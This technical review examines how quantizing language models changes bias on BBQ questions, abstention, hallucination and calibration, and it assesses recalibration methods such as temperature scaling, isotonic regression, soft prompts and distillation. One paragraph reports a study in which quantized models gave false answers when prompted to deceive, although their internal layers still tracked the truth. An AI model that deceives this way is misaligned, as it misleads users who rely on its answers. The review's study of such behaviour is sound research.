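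Averaged over the three models, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 0.764 at 16 bits to 0.631 at 3 bits. Rath and Maliakkal report a steady decline in each model, but they show the 4-bit share only in a graph.

They also checked for new stereotyped answers. They called a question "unbiased" if the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer in its five attempts, and measured the share of these questions that got at least one stereotyped answer from the quantized model. The table lists these shares with the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

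| Model | New at 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity rise at 4 bits | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.80% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 3.96% | 27.5% |

The paper's abstract doesn't match these figures. It says perplexity rises by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, which is true only of Mistral, and it gives the lowest share of new stereotyped answers at 4 bits as 2.5% instead of 2.2%. The text also gives the ratio of Mistral's 17.7% to its 10.2% as 173 instead of 1.7. These errors matter because Rath and Maliakkal argue that standard quality measures miss the damage, but a 10.5% rise in Phi's perplexity at 4 bits would be easy to notice.

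They did not run an ordinary accuracy test. The share of "unknown" answers is the accuracy on these questions, so the models lost 13.3 points of accuracy at 3 bits. A loss of this size isn't unusual at 3 bits. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports that four other models quantized to 3 bits lost 2.5 to 20.5 points on MMLU, where abstaining is never right.

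### Were the stereotyped answers new?

Rath and Maliakkal describe the new stereotyped answers as new behaviour rather than an existing tendency made stronger, but their sampling settings make this hard to tell. They used a temperature of 0.3, which divides every logit by 0.3 before the softmax and so makes the most probable answer even more likely. If a model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.80 and the stereotyped answer 0.20, a temperature of 0.3 lowers the stereotyped answer's probability to about 0.01, which leaves a 95% chance that it never appears in five attempts. A question with a considerable leaning towards the stereotype could easily have counted as unbiased.

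The changed answers were at least consistent. Rath and Maliakkal's averages imply that the questions whose answers changed at 3 bits drew the stereotyped answer in 88% to 92% of attempts. But the low temperature exaggerates this consistency too, because when one of two logits leads by 1.0, it gives that option a probability of 97%.

The outcome on some questions would have changed even if Rath and Maliakkal had rerun the 16-bit model with new seeds, and they didn't measure how many. The 8-bit results suggest the number is small, since random variation and 8-bit rounding together changed the outcome on at most 0.9% of questions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) controls for random variation by restarting the unquantized model. Both 8-bit versions of one model differed from the original by more than the restarts did, so small effects of 8-bit rounding can be real.

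### Lost judgment or general damage

Rath and Maliakkal's explanation is that quantization selectively weakens a model's ability to recognise that information is missing, so the model falls back on stereotypes from its training data. General damage to the model could produce similar figures. If quantization made every kind of answer more random, the share of each of the three options would move towards one third. "Unknown" answers would fall because they started above that level, and stereotyped answers would rise because they started below it.

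One of Rath and Maliakkal's own results supports general damage. On questions that had drawn the stereotyped answer at 16 bits, the average share of stereotyped answers fell from 0.958 at 16 bits to 0.706 at 3 bits. (They describe these as questions that always drew the stereotyped answer at 16 bits, so the first figure should have been 1.0.) They write that compression seems to disrupt all learned patterns "indiscriminately", which is hard to reconcile with selective damage.

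The overall shares allow a rough test. Subtracting the "unknown" and stereotyped shares from 1 gives the share of answers that named the other person, against the stereotype. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the 16-bit shares, assuming the measured fall in "unknown" answers.

| | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Other person | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.764 | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.114 |
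| 3 bits | 0.631 | 0.242 | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| If all answers moved towards chance | 0.631 | 0.224 | 0.145 | 0.079 |
| If the lost "unknown" answers followed the original preference for the stereotype | 0.631 | 0.274 | 0.095 | 0.178 |

The measured gap stayed the same, which falls between the two predictions, somewhat closer to chance. The answers that were no longer "unknown" split almost evenly between the two people, so on average the models named someone more often but didn't favour the stereotype by a wider margin.

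The average may hide differences between models. At 3 bits, Mistral gave the stereotyped answer more than a third of the time. At 16 bits, its share was below a third, since 71% of the questions drew no stereotyped answer. A drift towards uniform guessing would move that share closer to one third but not past it, so it can't explain Mistral's result.

Noise in the logits could still shift answers from "unknown" to the stereotyped one, because when noise changes the top answer, the runner-up usually replaces it. Suppose the logit for "unknown" is 0.5 higher than the logit for the stereotyped answer, the third option is far behind, and quantization adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to that gap. The stereotyped answer would then win about 40% of the time, without any special damage to the model's judgment. This fits Hua and colleagues' finding that uncertain answers change most often.

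Perplexity, a measure of general damage, is a poor guide to how many "unknown" answers a model loses. At 3 bits, Qwen's perplexity rose almost three times as much as Mistral's, but Qwen had only a third as many new stereotyped answers. Its margins in favor of "unknown" may have been wider before quantization. On 92% of the questions, Qwen never gave the stereotyped answer at 16 bits.

Rath and Maliakkal left out the BBQ questions that could distinguish between the two explanations. In these questions, the passage states which person is meant, so "unknown" is wrong. If quantization pushes all answers towards chance, "unknown" should become more common here and accuracy should fall. If quantization specifically makes the model less likely to answer "unknown", that answer should stay rare or become rarer, and accuracy should fall much less.

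Random noise of the same size as the rounding error would be another useful control. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, such noise raised refusals in some runs and lowered them in others, with an average change close to zero. The real rounding errors each pushed refusals in a particular direction, and enlarging the error increased the shift. If "unknown" answers behave the same way, a drop in them in one 4-bit version may come from that version's particular rounding errors and not from 4-bit precision in general.

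### Stereotyped answers in four more models

Marcuzzi and colleagues measured the gap between stereotyped and opposite answers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and two reasoning models on BBQ questions about gender, race and religion, and let the models reason before answering. On ambiguous questions, the gap should narrow if answers drift towards chance and widen if they return to stereotypes. The table gives the results for the two models without special training in reasoning.

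| Version | Llama, MMLU accuracy | Llama, gap in points | Qwen, MMLU accuracy | Qwen, gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1% | 3.8 | 79.7% | 2.2 |
| 8-bit AWQ | 62.0% | 5.7 | 79.9% | 2.2 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 64.8% | 7.0 | 78.7% | 1.6 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 58.5% | 6.3 | 79.2% | 3.0 |
| 3-bit AWQ | 42.6% | 13.0 | 74.6% | 2.2 |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | 47.5% | 2.3 | 75.1% | 2.3 |

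With 3-bit AWQ, Llama lost a third of its MMLU accuracy and its gap more than tripled, whereas a drift towards chance would have narrowed it. With SmoothQuant, Llama lost a quarter of its accuracy and its gap did narrow, as expected from such a drift. Qwen's gap hardly changed under either method. Neither explanation therefore holds for every model and method.

Unreadable replies can't account for Llama's wider gap. At 3 bits, 21.9% of its BBQ replies contained no answer in the requested form, compared with 1.6% for the original model, and Marcuzzi and colleagues left these out of the score. If all of them had counted as "unknown", the gap would still have been about 10 points, assuming they were as common on ambiguous questions as on the others.

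A wider gap indicates a stronger pull towards stereotypes, but it doesn't measure how often the model answered "unknown". Marcuzzi and colleagues measure something closer to this with DiscrimEvalGen, a test in which the model either picks which of several social groups should receive a benefit or chooses "Prefer not to answer". All four models chose that option less often under stronger quantization. However, the test has only 140 prompts, and 52.9% of Llama's replies at 3 bits were unreadable, which leaves about 66 readable ones. Declining to pick a group is also closer to a judgment about fairness than to an admission of ignorance.

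### When the answer or the confidence goes missing

Quantization can break a reply's format without changing its answer. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that 4-bit models usually still produced the right number on school mathematics problems, but some Qwen models more often failed to put it in the expected format. Software that counts every reply it cannot parse as an abstention would therefore overcount abstentions.

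The published share of "unknown" answers could also be too low. Rath and Maliakkal limited replies to five tokens, left out those without a readable choice and didn't report how many they left out. If the 3-bit models more often began a sentence such as "The passage doesn't say" instead of giving a letter, those answers would be missing from the count. Rath and Maliakkal acknowledge that unreadable replies could have biased their results.

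Stated confidence can disappear in the same way. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, asked Qwen2-VL-2B to identify food in 100 photographs and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The test used each photograph in its original form and with 18 kinds of degradation, such as blur or low light.

| Qwen2-VL-2B | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% |
| Replies with a confidence number | 99% | 64% |
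| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The 4-bit model often named the food without stating its confidence. Software that accepted these replies would have no stated confidence to check, and software that deferred them would defer more than a third of the questions, although accuracy had fallen by only 1.6 points. Even at 16 bits, the stated confidence was of little use, with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

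The format change may also explain some of the fall in the AUROC of token probability. When a reply had no separate answer line, Ferdous averaged the token probabilities over the whole reply, so the two versions' scores don't always cover the same kind of text. The test used only one small model and 100 photographs, so it is better evidence that the format can fail than of how often it will.

Abstentions in free text are even harder to count. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions that models should sometimes decline, 32.4% of replies to unanswerable questions rejected the question's premise when the models had no documents to consult. A search for "I don't know" would miss these replies. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a second language model to decide whether a reply is an abstention, and counts strong caveats as abstentions too. Tests that compare a quantized model with its original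 on such benchmarks are hard to find.

### Hallucination rates

A hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measures how often models invent software packages when they write shell commands. On questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the rate for a model with 0.5 billion parameters rose from 40.60% at full precision to 43.04% at 8 bits. Rates rose far more at 4 bits, and smaller models became almost unusable for the task. Rath and Maliakkal cite earlier experiments on Llama-2 chat models that also found little change in hallucination at 8 bits and a noticeable increase at 4.

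A model can hallucinate more without abstaining less. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and says "I don't know" to 20.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Quantized model that lost knowledge | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Quantized model that abstains less | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Both quantized models give 30 false answers, so the hallucination rate alone doesn't show that only the second has become less likely to abstain.

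Confidence doesn't reliably fall when quantization damages a model, either. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tests small models after plain rounding. Going from 8 bits to 3 cut a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49% to 25%, but its average confidence rose from 67% to 77%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's confidence fell from 91% to 62%, but its accuracy fell more, from 67% to 27%.

A quantized model may also retain information that it doesn't use in its answer. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) covers models quantized to between 4 and 2 bits. Their internal layers still distinguished true statements from false ones, but the models gave false answers when prompts encouraged deception. Results were stable with honest and neutral prompts. Full-precision models can also follow misleading prompts, so measuring the effect of quantization requires a comparison with the original models.

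### Testing abstention before and after quantization

Zong and colleagues describe a procedure that could separate a loss of knowledge from a change in willingness to abstain, although they didn't apply it to quantization. The model first answers or says "I don't know". Whenever it abstains, the researcher asks for its best guess anyway. Two shares then describe how well the model chose when to abstain:

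error capture = abstentions among wrong answers / all wrong answers

correct retention = answers given at once among right answers / all right answers

Both formulas count the forced guesses as answers. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives a score of 1 for perfect abstention and 0 when abstention is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

In an invented example, the original and quantized models each abstain on 300 of 1,000 questions, and each gets 600 right when forced guesses are counted.

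| | Abstentions on the 400 wrong answers | Abstentions on the 600 right answers | Error capture | Correct retention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Quantized | 160 | 140 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

Quantization leaves accuracy and the number of abstentions unchanged, but the model abstains much more often on questions it would have answered correctly. It now gives 240 wrong answers without abstaining, up from 160. If quantization had made the model abstain less often regardless of whether its answer was right, a stronger instruction to abstain might be enough to fix the problem.

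The procedure requires only the model's text, so developers can run it on the exact quantized file they plan to use.

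## Recalibrating a model after quantization

Developers can often correct the average mismatch between a quantized model's confidence and its accuracy by adjusting the confidence after quantization. This takes about a thousand labelled answers and no change to the weights. But simple adjustments can't restore answers that quantization changed, or remove errors in confidence that differ from question to question. Methods that train extra parameters or keep the quantized model's probabilities close to the original's can do more, but there is little evidence that they improve calibration.

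### Fitting a single temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. With two options, it turns the margin m into m / T, so a T above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled answers kept apart from the final test:

log loss = −(1 / n) × Σ [ y_i ln c_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − c_i) ]

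Here c is the confidence after scaling, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a quantized model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.90 each and gets 80 right, and answers another 100 with a confidence of 0.70 each and gets 65 right. The margins for these two confidence levels are 2.20 and 0.85.

| T | 0.90 becomes | 0.70 becomes | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.599 |
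| 1.25 | 0.853 | 0.663 | 0.579 |
| 1.54 | 0.806 | 0.634 | 0.574 |
| 2.00 | 0.750 | 0.604 | 0.580 |

The best temperature is 1.54, which lowers ECE from 0.075 to 0.011. The first group is still slightly overconfident and the second slightly underconfident, because a single temperature can't fit both exactly.

This T is different from the sampling temperature that users set when generating text. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that users usually adjust sampling temperature by hand, without labelled data, to make the text more or less varied. A recommended sampling temperature of 0.6 is therefore no guide to calibration.

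### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression sorts the labelled answers by confidence and fits a step function whose probabilities never decrease as confidence rises. It can therefore adjust different levels of confidence differently, rather than applying one factor to all of them.

The eight yes-or-no answers from the ECE example show how this works. Of the two answers at 0.60, one was right. Both answers at 0.70 were right, the one at 0.85 was wrong, and all three at 0.90 or above were right. Since accuracy drops between 0.70 and 0.85, the method merges those three answers and gives each a new confidence of 0.67, their combined accuracy. Answers at 0.60 get 0.50, and answers at 0.90 or above get 1.00.

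A confidence of 1.00 based on three answers is too high, and isotonic regression often makes this mistake when data are scarce. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) recommends a related method, the Venn-Abers predictor. For each new answer, it fits the staircase twice, once as if the answer were wrong and once as if it were right. A new answer with a confidence of 0.90 would get 0.67 and 1.00, and the wide gap shows that eight labelled answers are too few.

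### What rescaling cannot repair

Temperature scaling never changes which option has the highest probability, so it can't restore an answer that quantization changed. With two options, it also keeps the order of answers by confidence, so AUROC stays the same and a threshold of 0.90 on the old scale selects the same answers as 0.806 on the new one. Scaling therefore helps mainly when people read the confidence as a probability, or when a system uses the required reliability as its threshold, as some model cascades do. Isotonic regression doesn't reverse the order either, but it creates ties, such as the one between 0.70 and 0.85 above.

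If quantization shrinks all margins by the same factor, a temperature can fully reverse the effect, but it can't remove random noise. In the earlier example with noise of 0.5, a temperature of about 1.11 removes most of the overconfidence, and answers with a quantized margin of 3 get a confidence of 93.7%, close to their actual accuracy of 93.8%. Before quantization, though, about two thirds of these answers had probabilities between 91.1% and 96.5%, and the temperature corrects their average without recovering those differences.

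A temperature can't correct a shift towards one option either, because it leaves a probability of 0.5 at 0.5. Many decisions between "answerable" and "unanswerable" in the SQuAD2 test seem to have moved the same way, so developers would also need to add an offset to the margin. Yang and colleagues tried one offset per option, which raised average accuracy from 68.3% to 69.9% on six multiple-choice datasets but lowered it from 62.0% to 59.9% on their three other tasks.

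### Temperature scaling on 4-bit models

Yang and colleagues also fitted a separate temperature for each combination of model and dataset. The table shows the average ECE of the 4-bit versions minus that of the full-precision models, before and after scaling.

| 4-bit version | Three core tasks | Six multiple-choice datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, Wikipedia text | −0.009 → −0.091 | +0.015 → −0.048 |
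| GPTQ, random question-answering examples | −0.003 → −0.097 | +0.002 → −0.055 |
| GPTQ, three quarters uncertain examples | +0.002 → −0.102 | +0.004 → −0.056 |
| bitsandbytes | +0.012 → −0.091 | +0.015 → −0.050 |

After temperature scaling, the 4-bit models were better calibrated than the originals, which apparently were not scaled. Scaling lowered ECE by 0.06 to 0.10, while quantization had changed it by at most 0.015 on average, so most of the error that scaling removed must have existed before quantization. Yang and colleagues also seem to have fitted each temperature on the questions used for testing, which makes the results look slightly better than they are.

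More flexible adjustments can change the model's answers. When Yang and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the scores of all the options, accuracy on the three core tasks rose from 62.0% to 79.8%. The full-precision models had scored only 64.8%, so the method did more than recover the accuracy lost to quantization. It may have learned which options tend to be right in those datasets, or benefited from being tested on the same answers it was fitted to. Agreement with the original models' decisions fell from 79.1% to 68.8%, which is a drawback for a developer who wants the quantized model to behave like an original that has already been tested.

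### Soft-prompt tuning

Zhong and colleagues proposed a soft-prompt method specifically for quantized models. A soft prompt is a series of vectors placed before the input, where the model would normally receive word vectors. Training adjusts these vectors directly, so they need not match any real words.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Create 256 vectors from a written instruction to read the question carefully and answer accurately.
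2. Freeze all the weights of the quantized model.
3. Put the vectors before a training example and run the model.
4. Calculate the loss, which is high when the model gives the target text a low probability.
5. Adjust only the vectors to reduce the loss, and make 50 passes through the training data.

For soft tokens e_1 to e_k, a question q and a target text t_1 to t_n, the loss is

L = −Σ log P(t_(i+1) | q, e_1, …, e_k, t_1, …, t_i)

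The training data come from ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, the same two datasets used for testing, with at most 4,000 examples from each. Each example contains a question, its correct answer, a model's answer and a label for whether the model was right. The paper doesn't clearly describe a separate set of test questions.

Zhong and colleagues justify the loss with a proof that it is an upper bound on UBCE. But for the bitsandbytes version of Mistral, the validation loss was 0.21, lower than the UBCE after tuning, which was 0.38 for stated confidence and 0.46 for the yes-or-no check. The reported loss therefore isn't an upper bound on these errors. It probably averages over many easily predicted tokens, so a low value doesn't guarantee good calibration.

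Error fell in 38 of 48 comparisons. The table gives the range of changes for each model across both datasets and both quantization methods.

| Model | Yes/no check, Brier | Yes/no check, UBCE | Stated confidence, Brier | Stated confidence, UBCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.3% to +16.4% | −13.9% to +9.5% | −31.5% to +16.1% | −35.1% to −19.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | −43.0% to −35.1% | −11.8% to −7.0% | −44.0% to −26.2% | −46.3% to −22.7% |
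| Qwen-2.5-7B | −14.6% to +5.4% | +40.1% to +52.6% | −53.4% to −40.4% | −52.1% to −35.3% |

For Qwen's yes-or-no check, UBCE rose by between 40% and 53%, although the Brier score changed much less and fell in two of the four cases. A fall in confidence alone could explain this. If 70% of answers are right, a model that always gives 0.90 confidence has the same Brier score as one that always gives 0.50, but the second model's UBCE is 47% higher.

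The Mistral results suggest that tuning corrects more than the effects of quantization. Quantization changed Mistral's Brier scores by at most 3%, yet tuning cut them by 26% to 44%. Tuning would probably have improved the full-precision model too, but Zhong and colleagues don't report results for that.

### Were the simpler methods a fair test?

Zhong and colleagues state that their method beats temperature scaling and isotonic regression on every metric. The table gives their Brier scores for Mistral on ARC-Challenge. The last row, which isn't in their paper, shows the Brier score from always giving the model's reported accuracy before tuning (64.8% for GPTQ and 66.0% for bitsandbytes) as the confidence.

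| Method | GPTQ, yes/no | GPTQ, stated | bitsandbytes, yes/no | bitsandbytes, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.261 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.248 |
| Soft prompt | 0.181 | 0.244 | 0.176 | 0.286 |
| Always stating the accuracy | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.224 | 0.224 |

The claim fails in the last column, where the soft prompt has the worst Brier score of the three methods. The temperature-scaling scores are also almost exactly what a constant confidence of 0.5 would give, presumably because the fitted temperature was so high that it erased nearly all differences in confidence.

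Both simpler methods do worse than giving the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer. This comparison is approximate because the paper doesn't report what share of the pooled answers was right, but always stating the true share can't score worse than 0.25. Isotonic regression scored 0.261 and 0.298 on the yes-or-no check, even though it can fit a constant. This suggests that it was fitted on too little data, or on data unlike the test answers.

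The soft prompt clearly improved Mistral's yes-or-no check. For stated confidence, however, it too scored worse than always giving the model's accuracy as the confidence, so the evidence that it works better than a properly fitted simple method is weak.

Tuning also changed the models' accuracy. The GPTQ version of Mistral improved from 64.8% to 74.6% on ARC-Challenge, and the bitsandbytes version from 55.5% to 71.7% on CommonsenseQA. If a model's confidence on every question equals its overall accuracy, it is perfectly calibrated, yet a rise in accuracy from 64.8% to 74.6% would still lower its Brier score from 0.228 to 0.189, or 17%. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from higher accuracy. Outside the training tasks, the bitsandbytes version of Llama lost 1.8 points on MMLU.

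### Restricting the output to a few tokens

*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Low-Bit Quantized LLMs for On-Device Inference* (Sparrenberg, Schneider et al., 2026) restricts the model's output to one token from a short list of permitted decisions and applies a temperature-scaled softmax to the logits of those tokens.

Sparrenberg and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits. Three of the four benchmarks (README++, CompLex-ZH and GIRAI) require a numerical value, and the fourth, DarkBench, is a classification task. They found that 4 bits worked best, particularly when the prompt included a few examples. On some tasks, the quantized models matched or beat GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

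The method avoids the problem that Ferdous found in a small 4-bit model, which left out its confidence in more than a third of its replies. But good results on a task don't show that the probabilities are calibrated. To calibrate them, developers have to fit the temperature to some labelled answers and check it on others. If the model is allowed to abstain, the list should also include an "I don't know" option.

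### Staying close to the original's probabilities

Another approach is to prevent the shift in confidence or reverse it through training. In quantization-aware distillation, the full-precision model acts as a teacher, and the quantized model learns to reproduce its probabilities. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the quantized model's:

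KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is 0.015 for the hypothetical shift on the chlorine question, which lowered the probability of bromine from 0.47 to 0.40.

*Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with ordinary quantization-aware training on a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, using about 0.3 billion tokens of training text for each. On held-out text, the average divergence from the original model was 0.004 after distillation and 0.311 after ordinary training. Yet ordinary training exactly matched the original's prediction loss of 0.408, while distillation scored 0.416. A model can therefore predict text as well as its original while assigning quite different probabilities, and reusing a threshold chosen on the original would then be especially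 risky.

Distillation also recovered accuracy. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the original model scored 46.0%, compared with 32.3% after plain quantization, 41.5% after ordinary training and 45.6% after distillation. Distillation needs no labels, but it requires the original model and a lot of computing power. Xin and colleagues used between 0.3 billion and 6 billion tokens to train each of their five models. *QATFactory* (2026) reduces memory use by training small added matrices and sharing one copy of the base weights between the teacher and the quantized model. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) uses similar matrices and synthetic text to repair 2-bit models.

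Copying the original model more closely does not make the quantized model better calibrated than the original. If the original gives 0.90 confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, a perfect copy will do the same. In Yang and colleagues' results, a quantization sample with three quarters uncertain examples preserved more of the original's SQuAD2 decisions than Wikipedia text did. But across all nine datasets, ECE was higher than the original's in 62.5% of cases with the uncertain examples and in 58.3% with Wikipedia text.

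Few methods report calibration error directly. *BayesQ* (2025) reports lower ECE than GPTQ at 3 bits, but the result is for an image classifier and the text classifier BERT. The paper also labels this result "Expected outcome".

Changing only the sampling settings takes less compute and can also bring the quantized model's probabilities closer to the original's. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) compares the two models' token probabilities on a few hundred unlabelled responses and chooses the temperature that brings them closest. Sampling from a 3-bit version of Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.6 was as random on average as sampling from the original at 0.74. Adding noise of the same size to the original's logits did not reproduce this effect, which suggests that quantization shrank the margins between logits as well as adding noise.

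A single temperature was still a compromise. A lower temperature usually matched the original model better where the most probable token stayed the same, while a higher one did where it changed, because it returned some probability to the token the original preferred. The cases where the token changed were few but accounted for most of the divergence. Choosing the best settings separately for every token would have removed 84% of the divergence, but this requires access to the original model.

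Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 23.7% to 51.0% with the chosen settings, a temperature of 1.01 and no cut-off for unlikely tokens, largely because the model got stuck in repetition less often. A temperature that improves the accuracy of sampled answers may be wrong for calibration. Athmaram and colleagues also found that the best settings varied with the model and the quantization method. This is a reason to doubt fixed corrections by bit width, such as the one *BitCal-TTS* (Patarlapalli and Avvaru, 2026) uses to decide when a 4-bit model should stop reasoning.

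### Refitting on the exact quantized file

Developers should recalibrate the exact file they plan to deploy, with the same prompt, software and way of reading confidence. Two 4-bit GPTQ files of the same model can behave differently because of their quantization samples alone. On that file, developers should repeat these measurements:

1. Accuracy, and the share of replies with no usable answer or confidence.
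2. The match between confidence and accuracy, using the slope b and offset a described earlier. If a is close to 0, a temperature of 1 / b is enough.
3. The error rate and the share of questions answered at the chosen threshold.
4. The coverage of any prediction sets, after setting a new cut-off. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tests what happens when the precision differs between setting the cut-off and using it.
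5. How often the model writes "I don't know" on questions it would have got right and on those it would have got wrong.

The number of labelled answers needed depends on how precise the result has to be. In the temperature example, the standard error of 1 / T is about 1.47 / √n, where n is the number of answers. With the 200 answers used there, the 95% interval for T runs from about 1.2 to 2.2, so an original confidence of 0.90 could become anything from 0.73 to 0.87. About 1,100 answers narrow this range to 0.77–0.83, within about three percentage points of the best estimate, and about 2,500 narrow it to within two points.

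Checking a threshold requires questions that were not used in the refit. If the true error rate among the answers shown is 5%, measuring it to within two percentage points takes about 460 shown answers, or about 650 questions for a model that answers 70% of them. A refit and a check at this precision take about 1,750 labelled questions in total, including those 650. Isotonic regression needs more, because each step of its step function depends only on the answers near it.

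### When only the quantized model is available

Developers can recalibrate a quantized model without access to the original model, since temperature scaling and isotonic regression use only the quantized model's confidence and the labels. They can also use these methods on models trained at 4 bits. If the logits aren't available, developers can apply isotonic regression to the confidence the model states in its answers or to the agreement among repeated samples.

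With only a few hundred labels, a single temperature is safer than isotonic regression. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) trains a small additional model on labelled data from several tasks to calibrate the language model on a new one. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token, using an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. Both methods address miscalibration caused by instruction tuning or training on human feedback, so developers would still have to test them on their quantized model.

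A different way of measuring confidence may also be less affected by quantization. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that softmax confidence got worse in a 4-bit Mistral-7B, while a method based on descriptions generated for each possible category did not. The comparison covers only one dataset.

Developers who have no labels shouldn't treat the model's confidence as a probability. They can still send a fixed share of the least confident answers to a reviewer and use the reviewer's verdicts as the first labels. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the confident answers, because a temperature fitted only to low-confidence answers could be badly wrong for the ones users see.
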